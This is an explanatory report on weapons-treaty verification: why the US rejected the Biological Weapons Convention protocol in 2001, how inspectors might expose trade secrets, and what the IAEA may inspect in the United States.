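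The critics were therefore right about the text. Mahley's better argument was that opponents of export controls would attack the wording again if the talks dragged on, but that seems a reason to finish quickly on Tóth's terms. The United States gave up wording it mostly liked when it rejected the draft, and the opponents of export controls kept their demands.

Mahley added that the Senate would probably not approve the protocol. This was easy to believe after the fight over the chemical treaty, though he did not say in his speech which provisions the Senate would object to. He admitted that some of the conditions the United States needed could "theoretically allow abuse" by other countries, but argued that any abuse would be obvious. Congress had taken the same risk in 1998, when it let the President refuse chemical inspections.

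### How the decision was made

On 10 July Mahley told the House that the administration was still making up its mind. He said that a protocol with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit could be devised, but that the countries in the talks were unlikely to agree on one. On 25 July he told those countries that no modification would allow the draft's mechanisms to achieve their objectives. Mahley had chaired a review of the text that spring, which a State Department official said had found 37 problems. According to Rosenberg, Secretary of State Colin Powell had already accepted the review's advice to reject the draft.

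Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the session that did not support the protocol. Several governments shared some of the American objections but wanted to keep negotiating. China, Cuba and Iran, which had raised serious objections of their own, criticised Washington the most harshly. Their criticism may not have been sincere, since the American decision spared them from either accepting visits or openly refusing them.

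Powell said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. Neither was a neutral witness. Clinton had publicly called for a protocol, but his agencies disagreed about it for years and no senior official settled the dispute. Mahley and Rosenberg, who agreed on little else, both gave this account. From 1995 to 2001 the United States wrote or co-wrote only 18 working papers for the talks, while Britain submitted 66. To accept the protocol, Clinton would have had to overrule several departments, and it isn't clear that he would have done so.

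Under Secretary of State John Bolton said in January 2002 that the Bush administration's strategy had been to stop "the momentum" of the seven-year process. This suggests the administration objected to the whole idea of a negotiated inspection system, not just this draft, so another round of drafting would probably not have satisfied it.

### The secret biodefence projects

On 4 September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, the *New York Times* reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed three secret American projects. The search for the sender of that autumn's anthrax letters exposed a fourth activity in December. Zanders and colleagues describe all four.

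| Project | Who ran it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision, 1997 to early 2001 | CIA | Built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spraying germs |
| Bacchus | A Pentagon agency | Assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts and ran it with harmless substitutes for anthrax |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Planned to engineer a more potent anthrax strain, to test the vaccine that American troops receive |
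| Dugway tests, from the early 1990s | Army | Made small amounts of dried, finely milled anthrax to test detectors and decontamination |

Officials said all this was defensive and therefore legal. The BWC allows work with germs for protective purposes and sets no limit on quantities. The bomblet had no fuse, and the Nevada plant never made a real weapons agent. CIA lawyers approved the agency's work, though apparently not unanimously.

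But the United States had left these projects out of its otherwise detailed annual reports to other members. Experts commonly treat bomblets, production plants and enhanced strains as signs of an offensive programme. If UN inspectors had found the same bomblet in Baghdad, American officials would hardly have accepted that it was for defence.

Zanders and colleagues call Washington's unwillingness to open these projects to scrutiny an additional reason for the rejection. The draft would have required countries to give an account of past defence programmes and declare current ones every year. Officials who knew about the projects therefore had a motive to oppose it, but no public document shows that they acted on that motive. Clear Vision had ended by the time of the decision, the Pentagon did not approve the new anthrax strain until October, and the exemptions that American negotiators had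 won might have kept some of the work out of the declarations. Secrecy about these projects was probably part of what Mahley meant by protecting biodefence, but it is unlikely to have been the only reason for the rejection.

Bacchus also supports his technical argument. Its organisers hoped that buying equipment for a germ factory would leave a distinctive trail that intelligence agencies could learn to spot, but they found none. If a government can build such a plant without attracting notice, inspectors who visit only declared sites have little chance of finding it.

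### The end of the negotiations

When the BWC's members met again in November 2001 for their five-yearly conference, Bolton proposed American alternatives to the protocol. He wanted each country to pass criminal laws against germ weapons, tighten laboratory security and write a code of ethics for scientists. He also proposed requiring members to admit international inspectors after a suspicious outbreak if the UN Secretary-General decided an investigation was needed.

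This last idea would have applied in the United States too. But in the detailed talks, the United States insisted that the Security Council, where it has a veto, should decide whether to investigate. It also objected to letting inspectors enter facilities. The deadly 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk came from a secret military laboratory, and inspectors who could examine only patients and soil might never have identified the source.

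Bolton accused six countries by name of having germ weapons programmes. Iran, one of the six, answered by citing the secret American projects and the limits Congress had put on chemical challenge inspections. Critics of those limits had predicted this kind of reply.

Two hours before the conference was due to end, the American delegation proposed terminating the mandate of the group that had negotiated the protocol. In return, it offered annual meetings without the power to negotiate. It had not warned its European allies, who were so angry that they refused to meet with it. The conference adjourned for a year without a final declaration.

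The United States then tried to make the resumed conference as short as possible. Boyd (2002), in *U.S. Attempts to Sink BWC Review Conference*, reports that an American official first suggested a ten-minute meeting. In its talking points, the United States threatened to name more suspected cheats if members discussed anything beyond the date of the next conference, and to demand an end to the negotiating group if the meeting ran long. That September, a panel of industry experts and analysts from the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, endorsed the rejection of the protocol but called the American alternatives "tepid".

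In November 2002 the members settled for annual discussions. Nobody formally abolished the negotiating group, but it has not met since August 2001.

Later administrations were friendlier to the treaty but did not revive the protocol. In 2009 Ellen Tauscher, President Obama's under secretary of state for arms control, told treaty members in Geneva that the United States would not reopen the talks, because a binding protocol would not achieve meaningful verification. Obama generally favoured arms control treaties, so his administration's agreement with Mahley is good evidence that the technical objection was more than a pretext.

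### President Trump's AI proposal

In 2022 the BWC's members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, whose topics included compliance and verification. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", an idea Russia called "brilliant".

In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) considered this a real change in tone from a government that had resisted such proposals for decades. He urged diplomats to act on it before the White House lost interest. AI could, for instance, scan public information for hints of a secret programme, but Fluegel reported that no expert expected it to solve the verification problem alone, and that some now believed true verification impossible.

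The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a disarmament specialist's account of what followed, is much less hopeful. Trump spent under two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and no government department published a plan. The working group met in December 2025 without receiving an American paper on the initiative. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, finally explained it to delegates at a lunchtime event. He suggested using AI to help countries fill in their annual reports, flag risky research, detect attacks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He returned to verification only in his last paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" without mentioning AI.

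The uses DiNanno listed would mostly involve sorting data, and none would require regular visits to American laboratories. The administration has not publicly said whether its system would include such visits. An AI system that read only public sources and official reports would avoid most of Mahley's objections about secrecy, but his first objection would still apply, because a country that was cheating would not report its secret laboratory.

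The working group had planned to finish in 2025 but needed three more weeks of meetings in 2026. Its draft report proposed another group to develop verification measures that might be legally binding. By the end of August 2026, only five days of negotiation remained, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington. Delegates had made progress on a way to review new science but were still arguing over controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology, much as they had in 2001.

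There is no public sign that the United States has produced a design for its AI system. When the working group met again in Geneva on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it by video that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group's recommendations are due to go to a conference of all the treaty's members in 2027.

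## How real is the risk that inspectors carry off trade secrets?

Donald Mahley rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 partly on the grounds that visits might expose business secrets. No company is publicly known to have lost a trade secret through an OPCW or IAEA inspection. American chemical manufacturers also worried about losing secrets, but they supported inspections of their own plants. Drug companies opposed routine visits to theirs. They had more to lose from a single leak, so the lack of known leaks from chemical plants is only partly reassuring for them.

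### How a secret could get out

Trade secrets can leak through the declarations that companies file before any inspector arrives. These tell officials what a plant makes and its capacity, which a competitor could use to estimate the plant's costs. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Potential Effects on U.S. Industry*, an advisory for companies, the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro (1997) warned that federal agencies would hold copies that anyone could request under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress largely addressed this risk in 1998 by exempting confidential business information from such requests.

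A trained engineer touring the plant can learn a lot from the size of a reactor or the order in which the pipes connect the equipment. The law firm advised companies to cover, remove or lock away anything irrelevant to the inspection, and to send a guide with each group if the inspectors split up.

Process records are more revealing, because they may give the temperatures, timings and quantities that make a process profitable. But inspectors who are not allowed to read them lose one of the best ways to detect cheating. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker 1998) describes how UN inspectors in Iraq went through plant records and found 17 tons of imported bacterial growth medium that the Iraqis could not account for.

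Samples are a much bigger worry in biology than in chemistry. A rival with a sample of a commercial chemical would mostly learn what the product is, which it could also learn by buying some. But a drug company may make its product inside an engineered microbe, and anyone who stole a few living cells could grow as many more as they wanted. Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin had been valued at more than $1 billion. Congress wrote in a 1999 law that "one bacterium strain can represent a large proportion of a company's investment".

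Finally, an inspector may remember what he saw. The OPCW normally employs its staff for no more than seven years, so most inspectors eventually need another job, and some will find one in the industry they used to inspect. Others return to governments that own chemical companies. The treaty requires inspectors to sign a secrecy agreement, but it expires five years after they leave, and a good manufacturing process can stay valuable for longer.

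### Why chemical manufacturers supported inspections

In 1978, fourteen years before negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, the American delegation invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association to advise it. Associations from Western Europe, Japan and Australia advised their own governments. The American association helped shape the rules on managed access and confidentiality, and then pledged its "unqualified support" for the treaty. Tucker considers this endorsement crucial to the Senate's approval. Jesse Helms opened a Senate hearing in April 1997 by warning that the treaty would expose American businesses to industrial espionage, a risk the chemical industry had already accepted.

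The industry also had a commercial reason to want the treaty. From 2000, members could no longer trade chemicals on the treaty's second list with countries outside it. If the Senate had rejected the treaty, American companies could not have exported those chemicals to member countries. Members were also due to consider extending the ban to the third list, which includes chemicals with very large commercial markets. Industry experts told Smithson that such an extension would badly hurt companies in non-member countries.

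But the likely loss was modest. Many of the plants made bulk chemicals by well-known methods, and inspectors could visit no more than 20 plants handling Schedule 3 chemicals in any country each year. The industry also had a reputation to repair, because chemical companies had made the poison gases used in the First World War.

### Why drug companies opposed routine visits

In May 1996 the executive committee of the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main association of American drug companies, endorsed the aims of the Biological Weapons Convention and said that a protocol to it could help reduce the threat. But in a white paper that Tucker summarises, PhRMA wanted inspections only when somebody had accused a company of a violation. It also wanted each inspection to require the votes of three-quarters of the governing council, the reverse of the chemical treaty's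 rule.

PhRMA assumed that nobody could produce good evidence against a legitimate drug company. Inspectors would therefore probably never have visited its members under this plan, so the association could support challenge inspections with little risk to them. It also doubted, as Mahley later did, that visits without an accusation would catch many cheats.

Besides trade secrets, PhRMA was concerned about "risks to commercial reputations" and the expense of more regulation, according to its July 1998 position paper, quoted in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*. A vaccine maker might lose customers just because newspapers reported that weapons inspectors had been to its factory, even if it had covered its equipment.

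The United States had proposed visits to clear up ambiguities in declarations. Industry sources told Lisa Seachrist of BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, that this would encourage companies to declare as little as possible, since every extra detail might prompt a question. That is a fair point, but a company that left out too much could also attract a visit, because negotiators were considering visits to sites that countries had failed to declare.

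Drug companies had less to gain from inspections than chemical companies did. Few people suspected them of making weapons, and because the draft protocol left any ban on trade with non-members to a later conference, they could stay out of the inspection system without losing customers.

The government also consulted the industry late. In September 1997, more than two and a half years into the talks, PhRMA representatives met with National Security Council staff and insisted that the United States adopt a negotiating position that would protect the industry. The White House announced a position in January 1998 without consulting PhRMA on it. The position ruled out random visits, which was much of what the industry wanted, but PhRMA still criticised it. Gillian Woollett, PhRMA's assistant vice president for biologics and biotechnology, argued that a country should need a legitimate case even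 to request a visit to clarify a declaration, because an unfounded allegation could seriously damage a company's reputation.

Relations improved later. In August 2000 PhRMA's specialists published a joint article with their usual opponents, the biological weapons group of the Federation of American Scientists. In Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues (2000), *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, the two sides agreed on several protections for American law:

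- The manager of a private site, rather than a government official, would decide what inspectors could see.
- A company would help write any declaration about its own plant and would have to approve it.
- Companies could comment on proposed inspectors before the government accepted them.
- Everyone on a visit would sign a confidentiality agreement based on the ones that companies already use with each other.

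The two groups still disagreed about visits that involved no accusation. The scientists thought them essential, and PhRMA did not think they were worth the risk. Earlier consultation might have made the industry friendlier, but a careful attempt to settle the disagreement failed, which suggests that the risk mattered more to the companies than not having been consulted earlier. A month later PhRMA declined to testify about the protocol before a House subcommittee, whose chairman, Christopher Shays, said he hoped the companies would overcome their "timidity".

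The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce also wanted weak inspections, and Defense and Energy had secrets of their own to protect, so PhRMA's position does not explain American policy by itself.

### The Russians at Pfizer

Foreign inspectors had already visited an American drug company, and the visit set back those who wanted more such visits. In 1989 a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and revealed a huge secret germ weapons programme. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow for three years, and in September 1992 the three countries agreed to allow visits to non-military biological sites in all three.

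David Kelly, a British microbiologist, was the only person to take part in all the visits. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), he writes that the Americans and British were really trying to investigate Russia, but that the Russians insisted on equal treatment and picked Western sites to inspect in return. In February 1994 they chose two Pfizer sites.

In 1994, Russian inspectors visited a plant at Vigo, Indiana, that the US government had built during the Second World War to grow anthrax and fill weapons with it. The plant was a ruin, and they found only equipment from the 1940s. The following week they went to Pfizer's site at Groton, Connecticut. Each visit came with 48 hours' notice.

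The three governments had agreed in May 1993 on rules to protect commercial information, including managed access and limits on samples and recordings. Pfizer was still so worried about its secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thought the visits were uncomfortable but "unlikely to compromise commercial interests". But he reports that they shocked the American drug industry, which still felt the effects eight years later. He lists the reaction of Pfizer and PhRMA as one cause of the American decision to reject the protocol.

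Kelly was well placed to judge what the Russians saw, but he advised the British government, which wanted a protocol, and Pfizer knew better than he did which details were valuable. There is no public evidence that Pfizer lost anything. Still, a company could reasonably be alarmed when its government asked it, at two days' notice, to admit officials from a country that was still hiding a weapons programme. Under the protocol, inspectors would have come from an international staff whose members the United States could reject, so the Pfizer visits were a harsher test than most companies would have faced.

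A month later the Russians visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which they suspected of making anthrax. It had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the Gulf War. The British foreign and defence ministries sent a joint team of advisers to help the company, which handled the Russians' requests comfortably and showed them that it had never done anything the treaty banned. This is only one case, and Evans may have had fewer secrets than Pfizer, but the visit suggests that an industry's opinion of inspections depends partly on how much its government helps during them.

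### Trials that the drug industry never held

Practice visits to drug plants could show whether inspectors would learn trade secrets. Other governments reported a dozen trial visits and concluded that companies could keep their secrets. The United States had carried out two trial inspections by 2001, but none at a commercial drug or biotechnology plant. Congress had called for such trials in the 1999 law, both during and after the negotiations. Smithson said in her *Prepared Statement Before the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs* (2002) that PhRMA had long ago offered technical help, but that nobody had yet held an industry trial.

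The available evidence is expert opinion. The Stimson Center brought together 35 specialists from drug and biotechnology companies, universities, research institutes and defence contractors, along with veterans of the two American trials, for a series of discussions on whether inspectors could monitor the treaty at all. The participants thought the draft protocol contained most of the right tools, including interviews, document reviews and sampling. To protect the host, they proposed something close to managed access.

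The 35 specialists' main complaint was that the visits were too small. The draft allowed four inspectors for two days, and Steven Projan, a research director at the drug company Wyeth-Ayerst, said such a team could not "get through to all of the bathrooms" at his site. The specialists wanted teams large enough to clear an innocent company properly. This is some evidence against the view that industry would accept only the weakest possible inspections, but the specialists were advising as scientists, and their employers had not promised to admit inspectors.

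The Stimson Center's *The Pivotal Importance of a Technically Sound BWC Monitoring Protocol*, a summary of the group's 2001 report, called for field trials before governments concluded any agreement. In November 2004, more than three years after the American rejection, another Washington research institute, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), published industry experts' plans for trial inspections. The chemical industry's association had passed on lessons from its own trials. So the best American evidence on whether a drug company can protect its secrets is only a set of detailed plans for trial inspections.

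### Costs and known leaks

The evidence from chemical inspections is better. In September 2000 Susan Koch, a Pentagon official, told Congress that the Pentagon's sites had hosted about 270 visits under the chemical treaty since April 1997, in a hearing published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001). Roughly 110 were inspections, which typically lasted three to six days. The other 160 were rotations of monitors, who stayed for three to six weeks at a time to watch weapons being destroyed. To the Pentagon's knowledge, none of the visits had led to the disclosure of sensitive information.

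The Pentagon had spent about $26 million supporting these visits by June 1999. Assuming the visits came at a steady pace, that is around $150,000 each, which Koch said was less than the Pentagon might have expected. Commercial plants pay far less, about $24,000 on average in the early years, because their inspections are shorter and involve no nerve agent. For a large company, hosting inspectors costs very little compared with the value of a good trade secret.

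Inspectors also appear not to have stolen trade secrets from companies. American plants have probably hosted around 300 OPCW inspections, and no company is publicly known to have filed a claim under the procedure Congress created to compensate for such thefts.

International inspectorates do leak other kinds of confidential information. In 2019 internal documents from the OPCW's investigation of the Douma attack appeared online, and the organisation's own inquiry found that two former inspectors had broken its confidentiality rules. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran often reach journalists. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside its headquarters. None of these cases involved a company's manufacturing secrets. But an inspectorate holds information from many companies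 in one place, and a foreign government may find it easier to break into its systems than to recruit an inspector. Vetting inspectors does not address that danger.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful theft might never be discovered. A company that saw a rival adopt its process would have trouble proving that an inspector, rather than a former employee, was responsible. It might also keep quiet, because complaining publicly would alert other competitors to the leak.

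The Pentagon's clean record over 270 visits makes a high rate of noticeable leaks unlikely. If each visit had a 1% chance of causing one, the chance of a clean record would be only about 7%. If the risk were one in a thousand, it would be about 76%. The difference hardly matters to a bulk chemical maker, but for a company with a microbe worth $1 billion, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its whole value is an expected loss of $1 million per visit, about 40 times what a chemical company spends on hosting inspectors.

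So PhRMA's caution was not irrational, but this calculation probably overstates the danger. The draft protocol allowed no samples on routine visits, so an inspector would have had to steal the microbe. A patent might also stop a thief from selling the product in the most profitable markets. And inspectors could have made at most seven routine visits a year in the United States, so most drug plants would have gone decades without one, or never had one.

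The safeguards seem to have protected secrets well, but they can also help a cheating host hide violations. In Russia, Kelly's teams worked under the same kind of managed access that Pfizer had, and he concluded that it had essentially failed there because it works only when the host cooperates. The Russians used legal definitions of a "site" to keep inspectors out of neighbouring buildings, and would open those buildings only if the inspectors gave up a visit elsewhere.

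## What may the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect in the United States?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may inspect any nuclear facility that the United States has listed as open to inspection. It may also ask to visit other places, but the United States can use managed access to limit what the inspectors see, as Pfizer did when Russians visited, or refuse entry without giving a reason or breaking the agreement.

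The IAEA has inspected about twenty American facilities since 1981, but in recent years it has regularly inspected only one, a plutonium store in South Carolina. This seems to be mainly because the IAEA has little to learn from inspecting a country that openly has nuclear weapons, rather than because the United States has refused inspections.

### President Johnson's offer

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts that the United States has nuclear weapons, so it does not oblige the country to accept safeguards.

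During the negotiations in 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to this arrangement. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their nuclear plants and learn industrial secrets, while their American competitors would have neither problem. By the end of the year the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, from the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation.

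On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that he was not asking any country to accept safeguards that the United States would not accept itself. He promised to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The United States was already known to be making nuclear weapons, so the purpose of the American offer was to place the same burden on American companies as on foreign ones.

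Inspecting every eligible facility under the American and British offers would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, because the two countries had as many such facilities as all the non-nuclear countries combined. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany agreed. The countries that had complained about unequal treatment therefore accepted from the start that inspectors would visit few American plants.

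The United States does have to accept safeguards in its Caribbean territories, under a treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. A separate agreement with the IAEA has covered Puerto Rico, the US Virgin Islands and the naval base at Guantánamo Bay, among other places, since 1989, as Hanks notes in *IAEA Safeguards at United States Commercial Nuclear Facilities and Locations*.

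### How the voluntary offer works

The voluntary offer agreement made Johnson's promise legally binding. The United States and the agency signed it in 1977, the Senate approved it unanimously in July 1980, and it took effect that December.

The American government alone decides which facilities are eligible for inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil plants, nominates each new plant, according to its *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*. Federal agencies then check whether the plant has direct national security significance. If it does not, the State Department sends the updated list to Congress, which can object, and then to the IAEA.

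The IAEA alone decides which of the listed facilities to inspect, though it must avoid singling out one American company among similar ones. It follows the same procedures at the selected plants as at similar plants in countries without nuclear weapons. The owner supplies design information and accounts for its nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts against what they find. The IAEA can also select a plant for reporting only, and the owner then submits the same kind of information but hosts no routine inspections.

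The United States may remove a facility from the list of those it has offered for inspection if the facility becomes involved in national security work. It may also move nuclear material from a listed facility to an unlisted one.

### How many facilities the IAEA has inspected

The first list had more than 200 facilities. In early 1981 the IAEA selected two commercial power reactors and a plant that made reactor fuel, and until 1988 it replaced them with others about every two years. From 1983 to 1985 it also inspected a plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, meant to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls unannounced a limited number of times. This access was unusually sensitive because centrifuges can also make material for bombs. The inspections at Portsmouth ended when the United States cancelled the project.

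In 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would put nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under safeguards, and this soon became the IAEA's main work in the country. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), in 2003 the IAEA inspected four of about 250 eligible facilities once a month, at Washington's request, to monitor surplus material. That comes to around 48 inspections a year, compared with roughly 900 worldwide. Since 1993 the agency had conducted no other inspections in the country, apart from some experiments at the United States' invitation.

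The Congressional Budget Office counted 19 facilities that the IAEA had inspected by 2004: six power reactors, six fuel plants, six Energy Department facilities and one other site. Senator Joseph Biden called the voluntary offer "more symbolic than real" in the Congressional Record's *Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004). He said the IAEA had safeguarded only two reactors and two fuel plants until 1994. He seems to have mistaken the number safeguarded at any one time for the total, but even the correct total is small for a period of more than twenty years.

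The IAEA has since stopped inspecting commercial plants. In December 2020 the NRC reported that the IAEA had not selected any NRC-licensed plant for inspection since 2010. The NRC counted 12 licensed facilities inspected since 1980, which matches the number of reactors and fuel plants in the 2004 figure, so the IAEA apparently added no new commercial plants between 2004 and 2020.

In a presentation from 2018 or later, Hanks, an NRC analyst, lists one facility selected for inspection, the plutonium store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and four selected for reporting only. Three of the four make reactor fuel, and the other is Urenco's enrichment plant in New Mexico. That plant uses centrifuges and sells in an international market, so it is the kind of plant Australia wanted the IAEA to inspect fully. If the IAEA only reads the plant's reports, Johnson's promise of an equal burden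 now has little effect on American industry.

The IAEA was still applying safeguards at selected facilities in the United States and the other four recognised nuclear powers in 2024.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

The Additional Protocol was a response to the failure in Iraq. Biden told the Senate that inspectors there would have had no mandate to look at an enrichment facility even if it had been across the hall from a declared one.

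Under the protocol, a country must also report its uranium mines, its factories for equipment such as centrifuges, its exports of such equipment, and research on nuclear fuel that uses no nuclear material. The IAEA can then ask for "complementary access", a short visit to resolve a question or look for undeclared work. It normally gives 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if its inspectors are already going to the site. It can also ask to take environmental samples at a place the country has not declared. But it is not allowed to systematically verify every declaration.

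The argument of 1967 came up again in the negotiations of the 1990s. Many non-nuclear countries tried to weaken the text, saying it would put their companies at a disadvantage against American ones. The United States responded by promising to accept the whole text, with an exclusion for national security.

The United States signed its own Additional Protocol in June 1998. President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate in May 2002, and the Senate consented on 31 March 2004. Congress passed the implementing legislation in December 2006, and the protocol took effect on 6 January 2009, as Goodman and Adams record in *Status of Implementation of IAEA Safeguards in the United States* (2019). Part of the delay of more than ten years came from security preparations, which the administration wanted to finish before the protocol took effect. Hostility in the Senate is an unlikely cause, since the committee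 had voted 19 to 0 in favour.

### How the national security exclusion works

Article 1.b of the American protocol, the national security exclusion, lets the United States set the protocol aside wherever it decides that applying it would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to related places or information. Under Article 1.c, the United States may instead let inspectors in and use managed access to protect the same things.

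Suppose an Energy Department laboratory studies fuel for power reactors in one building and designs warhead parts in the next. The department first decides what to declare, and it can leave out the warhead work. Linton Brooks, who ran the nation's nuclear weapons complex, told the Senate committee that his department would declare an activity only if it could safely let inspectors see it. The department could therefore also leave out the fuel research if a visit there would expose the warhead work.

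If the department declares the fuel research, the IAEA may later ask in writing to visit, giving its reasons. The department whose secrets the visit could expose then decides alone whether to admit the inspectors, admit them under managed access or refuse, though the President keeps authority over it. Managed access involves measures such as covering equipment, much the same as in chemical inspections. The department can also admit inspectors but forbid a particular method. The United States has told the IAEA that it will not allow environmental sampling of specific locations at any current or former weapons production site.

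The IAEA cannot contest any of this. In April 2002 the American ambassador to the agency, Kenneth Brill, wrote to its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, that decisions to use these rights were "not subject to interpretation by, or justification to, any other party". He added that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of them. ElBaradei did not reply, and Senate staff who visited the agency in Vienna found no sign that anyone there objected.

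Mark Esper, a Pentagon official, told the committee that the United States could "deny access to IAEA inspectors anytime, anyplace". Twenty years earlier, Vice President Bush had used much the same words to offer chemical inspections. Refusing IAEA inspectors under the exclusion would be lawful because the agreement itself grants that right, whereas a President who used section 307 to refuse a chemical inspection would probably break the chemical weapons treaty.

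Brooks insisted that the exclusion had limits, saying, "It's not a national inconvenience exemption". It does not cover trade secrets, for instance. A company can protect those only through the ordinary managed access in Article 7, which every country with an Additional Protocol may use.

But the public cannot check how strictly officials apply the limits. The published record omits the answers to two questions the committee asked. The first was what "direct national security significance" meant, and whether it covered only the weapons complex or also civil nuclear power. The second was why Brill's letter reserved the right to exclude some activities at civil sites.

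Defenders of the exclusion usually argue that the IAEA loses very little by it. An undeclared enrichment plant in Japan or Brazil would be evidence of a secret weapons programme, while one in the United States would be part of a weapons programme that is already public knowledge. This is a good argument for excluding weapons work but a weaker one for excluding civil work, because the United States promised other countries that its civil industry would be treated like theirs.

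The committee also asked why the United States would not declare all its unclassified activities, even those it could not let inspectors see. The administration answered that it might then have to turn inspectors away, which would damage its campaign to get other countries to accept them. Because the policy makes open refusals unlikely, a lack of refusals would be weak evidence of the United States' openness to inspection.

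### What the Senate required

Under two conditions set by the Senate, the President had to certify before ratifying that certain preparations would be complete within 180 days of ratification. One condition covered rules for the exclusion and managed access, along with counterintelligence training at sensitive declared sites. The other covered assessments of what inspectors might learn at such sites. When the committee reported in 2004, no final assessment existed. The Pentagon and the Energy Department had done ten assessments in 1999 and 2000, but these relied on assumptions that no longer held. Bush later certified in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Certifying Actions Related to the Protocol Additional* that both conditions would be met.

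The Senate also stated eight understandings:

1. The United States will carry out the protocol in line with Brill's letter.
2. The President will tell Congress about sites he adds to the declaration, or removes for security reasons. Congress has 60 days to disapprove an addition.
3. The protocol does not require the United States to hand over secret nuclear weapons data.
4. If the President decides there is persuasive evidence that an IAEA employee deliberately leaked confidential business information and an American company lost money, he will tell Congress within 30 days of the executive branch receiving that evidence.
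5. The President will report every year on efforts to get non-nuclear countries to adopt the protocol.
6. He will also report every year on American help to the IAEA in applying it.
7. The agreed list of managed access measures gives examples and is not complete. The President will notify Congress of any further arrangements and of changes to the protocol's technical lists.
8. Amendments take effect for the United States only as its Constitution requires.

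Most of these deal with relations between Congress and the President, and the United States did not have to send any of them to the IAEA. The first matters most to inspectors, because it commits the government to Brill's broad reading of its rights.

Congress added a few limits in the 2006 law. *IAEA inspections and visits*, a section of the U.S. Code, bars nationals of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism from entering to inspect under the protocol. The administration already rejected such inspectors automatically. It could reject others for any reason, and had turned down about ten in the previous decade.

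### What has happened under the protocol

The declarations are fairly extensive. The NRC says it has submitted several hundred entries since 2009 for its licensees alone. *Complementary access*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out the department's rules for visits to other companies. Under these rules, the IAEA can visit an undeclared place only with the government's agreement.

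A reliable public count of complementary access visits in the United States is hard to find. In 2004 officials expected "very few" each year and told the committee that the IAEA would not waste scarce resources on a nuclear-armed country. The agency had made only 86 such visits worldwide in 2002. An IAEA official told Senate staff that the agency's verification work cost less than Vienna's police department.

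The Congressional Budget Office estimated that extra inspections in the United States would cost the IAEA about $240,000 a year. It expected American agencies to spend $20 million to $30 million at the start and $10 million to $15 million a year after that, mostly to protect national security and company secrets. Their annual cost would be 40 to 60 times the IAEA's. The actual costs may have been lower if few inspectors came.

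### Did other countries follow the American example?

American officials defended ratification mainly as an example to other countries. Brooks told the committee that there was "simply no substitute for U.S. leadership" and that fewer countries would have accepted the protocol if the United States had not.

The case that the offers changed other countries' positions is strongest for 1967. Japan and the European countries had stated their objection before Johnson answered it, and West Germany and Japan publicly emphasised the importance of the American and British offers. Their change of position would be hard to explain without those offers.

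The administration said that its promise had been critical in persuading countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the Additional Protocol, and that their governments had used the promise to win over their legislatures. The administration was seeking the Senate's consent at the time, so it had reason to exaggerate. But the claim is plausible, because these countries had the same commercial worries as in 1967.

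The American promise and signature seem to have mattered more than ratification. By 26 March 2004, days before the Senate voted, 81 countries had signed protocols and 39, including Japan, had brought them into force. As of 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 countries with protocols in force and another 47 with safeguards agreements but no protocol in force. American ratification may have contributed to the increase, but the IAEA was also running seminars to encourage countries to join, and Bush had proposed letting only signatories import civil nuclear equipment.

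The American example probably had the least effect on the countries that Washington worried about most. Iran signed its protocol in December 2003, after its secret nuclear work was exposed and before the Senate had approved the American one. Pressure explains Iran's decision better than a wish to follow the United States.

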